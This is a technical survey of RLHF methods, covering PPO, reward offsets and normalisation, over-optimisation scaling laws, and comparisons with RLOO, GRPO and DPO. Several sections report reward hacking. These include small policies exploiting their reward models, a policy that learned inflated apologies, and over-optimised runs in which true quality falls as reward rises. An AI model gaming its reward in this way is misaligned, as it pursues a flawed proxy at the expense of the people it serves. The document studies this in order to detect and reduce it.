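There is little direct evidence from preference-trained rewards. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) trained policies of 70 to 410 million parameters with PPO and a Bradley–Terry reward model, though the reward model's comparisons came from deliberately damaged texts, not from people. In models below 200 million parameters, importance ratios passed a million within the first few steps. They attributed this to subtracting two similar log-probabilities in BF16, and switched to 32-bit numbers. They also clipped rewards, skipped any minibatch whose average ratio exceeded 5, and restored the previous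 parameters when an update produced invalid numbers. All fifteen runs then finished without collapsing.

Rounding in that subtraction can't alone explain a ratio of a million. A log-probability near −10 has a rounding error of at most 0.03 in BF16, so the ratio of two such probabilities could be off by about 6%, whereas a ratio of a million requires the log-probabilities to differ by 13.8. Something else must have gone wrong earlier in the calculation, and Haque and colleagues did not test the change of precision separately from their other safeguards. Huang and colleagues also trained in BF16, with summaries of at most 53 tokens, and the only failed runs they describe are the two in which a small policy exploited its reward model.

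## How the reward's offset, scale and errors affect training

Even when PPO's arithmetic is exact and its clipping works as intended, the rewards it receives can cause problems. Human comparisons don't determine the zero point of these rewards, and the scale depends on how often labellers agree. The comparisons also give little information about completions unlike any that labellers saw. All three affect PPO's updates, but only some of the resulting problems are instability in the usual sense.

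### Same preferences, different updates

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by an offset $f(x)$ that depends on the prompt. Such an offset leaves the logistic loss unchanged. They call a training algorithm invariant if equivalent rewards always lead to identical policy updates on the same prompts and completions. They prove that DPO is invariant and that PPO is not, provided the value network starts from the same parameters for both rewards.

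The proof follows the offset through PPO's advantage estimates. The reward model's score arrives with the last token, $T$, so the offset enters only the last one-step error. GAE then passes it back to earlier tokens, so each advantage $\hat A_t$ becomes

$$\hat A'_t=\hat A_t+\lambda^{T-t}f(x).$$

In the earlier three-token completion with $\lambda=0.95$, the advantages were 0.76, 0.38 and 0.5. Adding an offset of 10 to the reward changes them to 9.79, 9.88 and 10.5, so PPO would push hard to make all three tokens more probable, however good or bad they are.

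If the value network's predictions also rise by $f(x)$, they cancel the increase in reward and the updates are the same as before. The offset is therefore a problem only until the value network has learned it. The network may quickly learn a constant shared by all prompts, but an offset that differs between prompts is harder to learn, because the network must predict it from the prompt alone and may see each prompt only a few times.

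Starting the value network as a copy of the reward model solves part of this. A constant in the reward head carries over to every prediction the copy makes, so it cancels exactly. An offset that depends on the prompt may not carry over, because the logistic loss doesn't constrain the reward model's outputs before the last token.

When $\lambda$ is below 1, an unlearned offset can also bias the length of the answers. The extra advantage $\lambda^{T-t}f(x)$ is larger if the completion ends soon after token $t$. With an offset of 10 and $\lambda=0.95$, a token gets an extra 6.0 if the completion ends 10 tokens later, but only 0.8 if it ends 50 tokens later. PPO would therefore favour tokens that lead to shorter answers, or longer ones if the offset is negative. At $\lambda=1$ every token gets the same extra amount, which adds noise but no bias.

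### Cancelling the offset with pairs

Wu and colleagues' remedy, P3O, samples two completions to the same prompt and uses only the difference between their rewards. Before clipping, each pair contributes

$$\tfrac12\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big).$$

On average this equals the ordinary policy gradient, with each completion's reward acting as the baseline for the other. In the earlier example with two possible completions, a pair gives an estimate of 0.5 if the completions differ and 0 if they are the same. These estimates average to the true gradient, 0.25, and their variance is 0.0625 at every offset. An estimate from two samples without a baseline would have a variance of 13.8 at an offset of 10.

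Wu and colleagues tested policies of up to 6 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts and a public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. They tuned the learning rate for PPO and reused it for the other methods, and they doubled PPO's batch so that every method used the same number of completions. On dialogue, P3O's reward was 0.1 to 0.3 higher than PPO's at the same KL divergence. The table describes each method's highest-reward checkpoint on dialogue. Online DPO applies the DPO loss to pairs that the policy has just generated and the reward model has labelled.

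| Method | Reward | KL from the supervised model | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | −1.195 | 0 | 113 |
| PPO | −0.613 | 7.0 | 109 |
| P3O | −0.302 | 9.8 | 80 |
| Online DPO | −0.298 | 12.0 | 89 |

In comparisons judged by GPT-4, P3O's answers beat PPO's 57.0% of the time and the supervised model's 69.3% of the time. Online DPO's answers beat P3O's only 45.4% of the time, although the two methods achieved almost identical rewards.

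The theorem is sound, but these results are weak evidence that the offset harms PPO in practice. P3O also drops the value network and GAE, and treats a whole completion as one action, so any of these changes could explain the gain. A more direct test would train PPO twice with the same reward model, adding a random constant for each prompt in one of the runs.

### Scale and the KL penalty

Multiplying every reward by a positive number $k$ changes the RLHF objective to

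$$k\,\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}=k\Big(\mathbb{E}[r]-\frac{\beta}{k}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big).$$

Multiplying the rewards by $k$ gives the same best policy as dividing $\beta$ by $k$. With Huang and colleagues' $\beta$ of 0.05, doubling the rewards gives the same best policy as lowering $\beta$ to 0.025.

The factor of $k$ outside the brackets also makes every gradient $k$ times larger. With plain gradient steps, this would be like multiplying the learning rate by $k$. Most developers use Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so the factor largely cancels. This is why Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, expected rescaling to make little difference to their PPO runs, most of which had no KL penalty. With a penalty, rescaling still changes the balance between reward and KL. The value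 network also has to learn returns $k$ times as large.

In the earlier paper *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) rescaled their learned reward every 100,000 steps to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. They chose 0.05 by trial and wrote that the setting was important for stable training.

Their agent used a form of Q-learning, which learns the value of each action, rather than PPO. Its loss also required the expert's action to be worth more than the alternatives by a fixed margin. Larger rewards would have weakened that margin's influence, much as they weaken a KL penalty with a fixed $\beta$. The sensitivity they saw may therefore come partly from a similar imbalance.

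A single $\beta$ also restrains the policy unevenly when scores spread more widely on some prompts than on others. If good and bad answers differ by 3 points on coding prompts and 0.3 points on poems, the same penalty is ten times weaker relative to the reward on code. *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal* (Peng, Song et al., 2023) addresses this by training a model to predict how much better a completion is than expected, while regulating the distribution of scores across tasks. The paper combines this with replaying selected training data so that the policy forgets less, and reports more stable training and higher win rates.

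### What normalisation discards

Developers usually rescale rewards before or during PPO. The common methods discard different information.

| Method | What the software does | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed normalisation | Measures the mean and spread of the initial policy's scores, then uses those two numbers throughout | The overall zero point and unit |
| Running normalisation | Updates the mean and spread as training goes on | Also the rise or fall in average reward over time |
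| Clipping | Replaces scores beyond a limit with the limit | Differences among the highest scores and among the lowest |
| Whitening | Divides the per-token rewards in a minibatch by their spread | The unit, which then varies between minibatches |
| Normalising within each prompt | Subtracts the mean for the prompt and divides by its spread | The prompt's offset, and whether its completions differed a lot or hardly at all |

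*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) recommends normalising the rewards in each batch, because an offset can add variance to the gradient. This removes an offset shared by all prompts, but not offsets that differ between prompts. The shift to zero mean that InstructGPT's developers applied once, before PPO, has the same limitation, as does the basic version of *REINFORCE++* (2025), which samples one completion per prompt and normalises advantages over a batch of 1,024 or more.

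Running normalisation can also change the effective KL penalty partway through a run. Suppose the policy's answers become more alike and the spread of their scores falls from 1.4 to 0.7. Dividing by the new spread instead of the old one doubles any given difference in score. If the software then adds the penalty with a fixed $\beta$, the effect is the same as halving $\beta$.

Clipping limits how much reward the policy can gain from an answer that the reward model badly overrates. One limit that Zheng and colleagues tried was 0.3 standard deviations from the mean. If the scores were normally distributed, this would clip 76% of them, and the clipped scores would show only whether each answer was above or below average.

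Whitening has a less obvious side effect. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) distinguishes it from fixed normalisation, which acts on the completion's score, while whitening acts on the reward at every token. Huang and colleagues describe an optional version, inherited from OpenAI's 2019 code, that subtracts the minibatch mean $m$, divides by the standard deviation $s$ and then adds the mean back:

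$$\frac{r_t-m}{s}+m=\frac{r_t}{s}+m\Big(1-\frac1s\Big).$$

The last term is the same for every token, so its total grows with the length of the answer. Suppose a minibatch of 50-token summaries has scores with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and KL penalties small enough to ignore. Each extra token then lowers the total reward by 0.016 points on the original scale. If the mean score were −1 instead, each extra token would raise it by 0.016. An arbitrary zero point can therefore determine whether whitening favours short or long answers.

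Normalising within each prompt removes the prompt's offset but can magnify noise. For example, scores of 2.00, 2.01 and 2.02 become the same three numbers as scores of 0, 1 and 2. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that, on reasoning tasks with automatically checked answers, when nearly all the rewards were equal, dividing by their tiny standard deviation inflated the updates. Subtracting the mean without dividing made training more stable.

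### Scores that are too close together

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be a poor guide for policy training. Razin, Wang and colleagues explain this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) using reward variance, the variance of the scores among the policy's completions to one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such completions.

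A large offset raises the gradient variance but not the reward variance. In the two-completion example, a gap of 1 between the scores gives a reward variance of 0.25, whatever the offset. If the gap shrinks to 0.01, the reward variance falls to 0.000025 and the true gradient to 0.0025. Training is then steady, because the ideal baseline still removes all the gradient variance, but extremely slow.

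Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on the time the policy needs to raise its average reward by a given amount. The limit grows in proportion to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance under the initial policy}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

If the reward variance is a thousand times smaller, the lower limit on training time is ten times longer. This limit applies to both the reward used in training and the true reward. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, so sampling noise does not cause the slowness.

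A second theorem shows that, for any initial policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to improve the true reward, while training with one that gets almost every ranking wrong can improve it quickly. In the theorem's example, the accurate model gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the policy is likely to write, while the inaccurate one scores one good answer much higher than the others and ranks the rest badly. The theorem covers only simplified policies, in which every completion has its own adjustable logit. A third result, for the same kind of policy, shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the initial policy.

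The main experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. The team trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own completions and completions from a public dataset. They built a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order, and put all the scores on a common scale. The table shows some of these reward models.

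| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's completions | Accuracy on the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained only on the policy's completions | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Only public completions | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy averaged over the two kinds of completion correlated at −0.40. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. The exact values mean little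 because they come from a handful of reward models, one of them built to demonstrate the effect.

The experiments used RLOO instead of PPO, but the theory should apply to any method that follows the same gradient. Scaling up all the rewards by a constant raises their variance but did not change the trends in preliminary tests. Razin and colleagues point out that when the true gradient is very small, noise may dominate its estimates, and scaling up the rewards magnifies the noise along with the gradient. The reward model's accuracy mattered more as training continued, because the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell.

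A follow-up, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, shows that some reward errors can speed up training. In a small simulation, the best answer had a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. The policy started more likely to write the mediocre answer, so training on the correct rewards put almost all the probability on that answer and then stalled. When the reward wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1, the policy moved straight to the best answer. An engineer could mistake a stall like this for a training fault, although the rewards and gradients were exact.

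### Reward models that disagree

In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with the same preference data and settings. The ten models gave widely different scores to the same answer about who created Superman. Banerjee and Gopalan attribute the spread to limited data and to randomness in training that stops after one or two passes over the data.

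Raw scores overstate how much reward models disagree, because each model has its own arbitrary zero point. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) made a fairer comparison by checking which of 16 answers to the same prompt each model scored highest. The top-scoring answer differed more than half the time between models that started from different pretraining runs, in both summarisation and dialogue. Disagreement also grew as the policy trained, because the policy became tuned to the particular reward model in use.

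Averaging over more completions doesn't correct these errors, but averaging over several reward models can help. *Helping or Herding?* found that this reduces but doesn't eliminate the exploitation of errors, and that it works less well when the reward models share a pretraining run, because they then make more of the same mistakes.

Banerjee and Gopalan instead strengthen the KL penalty on answers where the reward models disagree. In a simulation with 1,000 possible actions, this left the average true reward at 4.64 and cut its standard deviation from 0.13 to 0.04. However, if developers measure disagreement with raw scores, the arbitrary offsets inflate it and the penalty restricts the policy unnecessarily on some prompts. Developers can avoid this by first centring each model's scores within each prompt.

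### How over-optimisation grows

Over-optimisation begins when the policy has moved far enough for these mistakes to outweigh the reward model's useful information. Measuring it with people would take many comparisons, so Gao and colleagues replaced human judgement with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT work. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of completions, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimised policies against the smaller models.

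Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For PPO, the gain in gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. With $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, for example, it reaches 1.79 at a KL divergence of 20 and is back to zero at 148. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and almost the same $a$, which makes the peak higher and later. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size hardly improved on guessing.

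Best-of-$n$ sampling gave a similar rise and fall, described by $d(a-bd)$. This is strong evidence that over-optimisation does not depend on noisy policy gradients, because best-of-$n$ uses no gradients, value network or clipping. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits DPO and similar methods.

In Gao and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty acted like early stopping. It limited how far the policy drifted from its starting point, but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. The result is compatible with the PPO-max experiments, in which the penalty allowed much longer training, because a policy that drifts more slowly takes longer to reach the distance at which the gold score peaks.

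More comparisons help, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the problem as choosing among answers whose true rewards follow a bell curve. They prove that with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}.$$

Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The formula also suggests letting a policy move only about 2.3 more units of KL for each tenfold increase in comparisons.

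Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain and plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. They used best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of stored completions, and did not train policies. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses much more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so the suggested budget doesn't carry over directly to PPO. Another option is to collect fresh comparisons during training and retrain the reward model on them. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

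Not every error leads to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that adding a constant to the true reward can't make best-of-$n$ worse, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Gao and colleagues also analysed the case where the errors are independent of the true reward and both are normally distributed. If the two have equal variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of true reward on average, and the true reward never falls. A decline therefore requires more harmful errors, such as high scores for unusual answers that are bad.

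### Telling over-optimisation from an unstable run

The difference is easiest to see in a plot of true quality against the reward model's score, as below. The digits 1 to 6 follow an over-optimised run, calculated from the formula above with $a=1$ and $b=0.4$. This assumes that the score rises in step with $d$, as it roughly did for Gao and colleagues. The letters a to d follow an invented unstable run from the same starting point.

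```
true quality
1.8 |                  4
1.6 |           b
1.4 |        3                       5
1.2 |      a
1.0 |    2
0.8 |       c
0.6 |
0.4 |
0.2 |   d
0.0 |1                                               6
    +--------------------------------------------------
     0       2       4       6       8       10      12
                     reward-model score
```

After point 4, the over-optimised run keeps moving right as its reward rises, but its quality falls. The unstable run turns back after point b and loses both reward and quality. To an engineer who monitors only the reward, the first run looks like a success and the second like a failure. Running normalisation can hide both the rise and the fall in reward because it resets the average to about zero, so it helps to record the raw scores as well.

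People often use the same words for both problems. Peng and colleagues list reward hacking, another name for exploiting a reward model's errors, among the instabilities of RLHF. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give apologies inflated scores. The policy apologised more and more, and the paper calls the result a collapse of the reinforcement learning process. But the policy was successfully maximising its reward, and less noisy gradients would probably have produced the apologies sooner.

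To locate a run on the vertical axis, developers need a judgement of quality that was not used in training. People can compare answers from successive checkpoints, or a second reward model can score them. The second model should come from a different pretraining run, because a model from the same run may share the first model's mistakes and also give the apologies high scores.

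## Training without a value network or without reinforcement learning

If PPO is unstable because of gradient noise, methods that drop its noise-reducing parts should do worse. RLOO, ReMax and GRPO have no value network, and RLOO also works without clipping. DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, so it never estimates a gradient from the policy's own samples. Comparing these methods with PPO shows how much the missing parts contributed only if PPO was run well, and in some comparisons it probably wasn't.

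### Using other completions as the baseline

RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, samples $k$ completions to each prompt. The baseline for each completion is the average reward of the other $k-1$:

$$\hat g=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(r(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r(x,y_j)\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

In RLHF, the reward includes the KL penalty for the whole completion. The completions are sampled independently, so each baseline is independent of the completion it applies to, and the estimate is unbiased. An offset that raises every reward for a prompt raises the baseline by the same amount, so it cancels.

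In the earlier example, completions A and B are equally likely, A scores 11, B scores 10 and the true gradient is 0.25. If four samples contain one A and three Bs, A has a baseline of 10 and an advantage of 1, while each B has a baseline of 10.33 and an advantage of −0.33. Rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages. Over all possible sets of four completions, the estimate averages 0.25 and has a variance of 0.010, compared with 6.9 for four completions without a baseline. With $k=2$, the formula matches the one P3O uses before clipping.

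The baseline is itself an estimate, which adds some noise. If the rewards for a prompt have variance $s^2$, the average squared advantage is

$$s^2\Big(1+\frac{1}{k-1}\Big).$$

This is twice $s^2$ with two completions, 1.33 times with four and 1.14 times with eight.

ReMax, from 2023, uses as its baseline the reward of the policy's greedy completion, which takes the most probable token at every step. This baseline adds no bias because it does not depend on the random sample, and subtracting it cancels the offset that both rewards share. If the greedy completion's reward differs from the prompt's mean by $\delta$, the average squared advantage is $s^2+\delta^2$, which is lower than for RLOO with two completions when $\delta$ is smaller than $s$. Both methods generate two completions per prompt in this comparison, but RLOO trains on both and ReMax only on the sampled one.

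GRPO subtracts the mean reward of all $k$ completions in the group, including the one being scored. This gives RLOO's estimate multiplied by $1-1/k$, which a slightly higher learning rate would offset. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the update much more.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Normalising rewards within each prompt discards their scale as well as their offset. It also changes how much each prompt counts, because the standard deviation used as the divisor differs between prompts. With automatically checked answers and a success rate of $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing by it doubles the gradient for a prompt with a 50% success rate and multiplies it by about ten for one with a 99% success rate.

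Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, explain why dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards might help. They prove that the curvature of a prompt's average reward is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate on that prompt. The policy can therefore take larger steps on prompts that it nearly always gets right or wrong, and the division makes those steps larger. Their upper bound on GRPO's convergence time is REINFORCE's bound multiplied by 2.5 times the average standard deviation, so GRPO has the better guarantee if that average is below 0.4. If every success rate were 50%, the factor would be 1.25 and GRPO's guarantee would be worse.

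The proof assumes exact gradients, so the benefit it describes is unrelated to sampling noise. It also assumes that each question has one correct answer and that training on one prompt doesn't affect the others. In Ge and colleagues' experiments on maths problems with checked answers, dividing within each prompt helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model, mainly in the middle of training. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they couldn't distinguish the results with and without it.

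### The argument that variance is not a practical problem

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that RLHF mostly doesn't have the problem PPO solves, which is that noisy updates can do great damage when a policy starts from random parameters. RLHF starts from a fine-tuned language model, which already puts most of the probability on a few tokens at each step. In their supervised Llama model, after the first token, the most probable token at each step had about 60% of the probability, and the top 16 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary had more than 90%.

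They first tested this by running PPO with $\lambda$ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama policy and Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue (HH). The training reward rose with each increase in $\lambda$ and was highest at 1, the noisiest setting but also the unbiased one.

Yuan and colleagues got a different result on competition maths, where a policy $\lambda$ of 1 did much worse than 0.99. Answer length probably explains much of the difference, because noise accumulates over the tokens. Their maths answers could run to thousands of tokens, while most of the methods in Ahmadian and colleagues' dialogue experiments produced answers averaging 39 to 104 tokens.

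Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping took effect less than 5% of the time on average, so the policy was changing little between batches. Turning clipping off for both the policy and the value network did not hurt performance. Removing the importance ratio as well, with $\lambda=1$, either made no difference or slightly improved performance. However, they took only two gradient steps per batch, and clipping would take effect more often in a recipe that reused each batch more.

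The main comparison used 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia policies trained on Reddit summaries (TL;DR) and on HH dialogues, and Llama policies trained on HH. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones, and its dialogue answers with the preferred answers in HH. The table shows how often each policy won and the average length of the Llama policies' answers.

| Method | TL;DR | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama | Tokens per answer |
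|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 16.5 |
| Value network, λ = 1, no clipping | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% | 39.1 |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% | 47.2 |
| RLOO, 2 completions | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% | 58.6 |
| RLOO, 4 completions | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 60.6 |
| RAFT, 4 completions | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% | 62.4 |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% | 104.4 |

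RAFT samples several completions and trains the model on the one with the highest reward, using ordinary supervised training. It uses no baseline and never directly lowers the probability of a bad answer, yet it beat PPO in all three settings. RLOO with four completions beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points.

The team also added random noise to the rewards, with standard deviations of 1, 3 and 5. This directly raises gradient variance. RLOO's reward fell as the noise increased, but much less than RAFT's at the two higher levels. The noise affects RAFT more because RAFT keeps only the completion that appears to be best.

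### Was PPO a fair opponent?

In the Llama experiment, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, or about one short sentence. GPT-4 judged which answer was more helpful, so answers that short were likely to lose. The result suggests that PPO had failed in a specific way.

The method in the second row of the table also has a value network, but it sets $\lambda$ to 1 and omits clipping, and its answers were more than twice as long. Clipping had little effect in the other tests, so $\lambda$ is the likelier cause of the difference in length. With $\lambda$ below 1, an untrained value network or an unlearned reward offset can favour short answers, as described earlier. Ahmadian and colleagues did not test whether this happened in their runs.

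In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) got much better results from PPO on the same dialogue data. GPT-4 judged the answers from their 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy better than the dataset's preferred answers 57% of the time, tied 21% and worse 22%. Llama 2 is a better model than the original Llama, and the grading instructions may have differed, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain the gap between 32% and 57%.

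Tuning may have contributed too. Ahmadian and colleagues tried three learning rates for RLOO and two for PPO. They chose $10^{-6}$ for every method, so the extra rate gave RLOO no direct advantage. But $10^{-6}$ was the lowest rate they tried, and PPO might have done better with a lower one.

Their win rates generally rose as the number of completions per prompt increased from one to two to four, although the Pythia dialogue policy did worse with four than with two. More completions reduce variance by giving a better baseline and more averaging. They also give the policy more text to learn from, so the gain isn't purely due to lower variance. Still, the gain is hard to reconcile with the claim that variance is not a practical concern. The results better fit a narrower conclusion, that variance slowed learning somewhat but reducing it with a biased value estimate did more harm than good.

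The batches were also large, at 512 completions for Pythia and 2,048 for Llama. Averaging over 2,048 completions instead of 64 cuts the variance by a factor of 32, so a developer whose budget only allows smaller batches might have more trouble with variance. The team acknowledges that they did not check GPT-4's judgements against human ones or study over-optimisation.

### Testing larger batches

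Xu and colleagues test sampling noise more directly, because they improved PPO one change at a time and one change was a larger batch. They measured dialogue quality with a reward model not used in training. For the programming problems, automatic tests provided the training rewards, and the table shows how often at least one of five programs passed.

| Version | Dialogue score | Introductory problems | Competition problems |
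|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| PPO, batch of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| With normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| And a larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| And a slowly updated reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

The larger batch helped considerably on programming problems but made no difference to the score on dialogue, the only one of these tasks with a reward learned from human preferences. This supports Ahmadian and colleagues' position when answers are short and the policy is well initialised, at least once the advantages are normalised.

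The programming results also show why findings from tasks with checkable answers may exaggerate the role of noise in RLHF. The reward was 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. Success was rare on the harder problems, and when a batch contains only a few successes, they determine most of the update. Normalising the advantages raised PPO from far below the supervised model to about level with it on introductory problems, so the scale of the updates caused much of PPO's poor performance.

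### Gradient variance under different baselines

Choi and colleagues measured gradient variance during training for three baselines, in a set of experiments with automatically checked answers:

- RLOO with two completions per prompt
- DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with eight completions per prompt
- their own method, POISE, with two completions per prompt

POISE uses a small linear regression to predict the expected reward from the policy's hidden states and its uncertainty about each token, and uses this prediction as the baseline. The prediction for each completion in a pair uses the hidden states from the other, which keeps the baseline independent of the completion it applies to. The policy has already computed these states, so the method needs almost no extra computation.

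Computing the exact gradient variance for a model of this size is impractical, so the team estimated it from the running averages of the gradient and squared gradient that the Adam optimiser already keeps for each parameter. Subtracting the square of the average gradient from the average squared gradient gives a rough variance, which they summed over all parameters. DAPO's division by the standard deviation inflates this estimate, so they corrected for it.

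With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, POISE had the lowest variance throughout training. DAPO had the highest, and it drifted upwards. All three methods used the same number of completions per update, so DAPO covered a quarter as many prompts as the others. Its more accurate baseline did not make up for the smaller number of prompts, which agrees with the team's formula for the variance between prompts.

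The table gives average scores on 17 benchmarks, including an additional PPO run with a full-size value network and $\lambda=1$.

| Method | Completions per prompt | Qwen3 4B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 50.16 | 34.79 |
| RLOO | 2 | 56.42 | 48.32 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.75 | 47.96 |
| PPO | 1 | 57.24 | 49.33 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.10 | 49.92 |

Lower variance did not always mean a better policy. On Qwen3, DAPO scored slightly higher than RLOO despite its noisier gradients. PPO beat DAPO and RLOO on both models, so a value network can still be worth having when $\lambda$ is 1 and its errors can't bias the gradient. PPO also benefited from covering twice as many prompts per update as RLOO. The differences are only a point or two, and POISE's developers ran the comparison, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere.

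A smaller experiment on maths shows the harm from bias more clearly. When the team let POISE predict each completion's baseline from that completion's own hidden states, the average score fell from 50.1 to 40.7. PPO scored 49.3 in the same setting. The hidden states contain information about whether the answer is right, so the prediction tends to be high for good answers and low for bad ones. Subtracting it removes part of the signal the policy should learn from.

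Choi and colleagues also compared their regression with separately trained value networks that predict from the prompt alone. On held-out maths problems, the Qwen3 value network's predictions correlated with actual success rates at 0.68, compared with 0.87 for the regression. On coding problems, the figures were 0.06 and 0.61. Each predictor had only 4,096 training examples, which may be too few for a network with billions of parameters, and the regression could also use information from a written answer. Even so, the result adds to the evidence that a full-size value network can be a poor way to get a baseline.

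On some tasks the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm matters little. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (*When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, 2026) trained models to call software tools using the same language as the user's request, with the same rewards for PPO and GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning did about as well as the reinforcement learning methods and sometimes better. GRPO's extra gains were small, mostly in generalisation and in preserving the model's general reasoning.

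### How DPO removes the normalising term

DPO starts from the same optimal policy as RLHF. Writing $Z(x)$ for the sum that makes its probabilities add up to 1,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

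The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two completions to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels. The policy in training takes the place of $\pi^*$, so each completion's score is $\hat r=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Putting the scores of the chosen and rejected completions into the logistic loss gives the DPO loss:

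$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w-\hat r_l\big).$$

In the example with rewards of 11 and 10 and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives A a probability of 73.1% and B 26.9%, while the reference model gives each 50%. The two log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62. Adding $\log Z$, which is 10.62, to each log-ratio recovers the original rewards. The difference between A and B is 1 with or without $\log Z$, so DPO never has to compute $\log Z$, which Rafailov and colleagues linked to high variance in PPO.

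The gradient has the same form as a reward model's, so the pairs that the policy ranks wrongly get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate. Some noise remains because each batch contains different pairs and some labels are wrong, as is normal in supervised training.

DPO's stability is therefore consistent with the variance explanation but can't confirm it, because DPO also has no value network, importance ratios or separate reward model for the policy to exploit during training. Any of these could be the reason PPO is harder to run.

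### DPO and PPO on the same tasks

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on TL;DR, using a 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's about 57%. People comparing the two methods directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. In the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 54% of the time when its instructions mentioned conciseness, but only 47% when they didn't. Since the instructions alone shifted GPT-4's preference by seven points, the four-point difference in win rate is less reliable than it looks.

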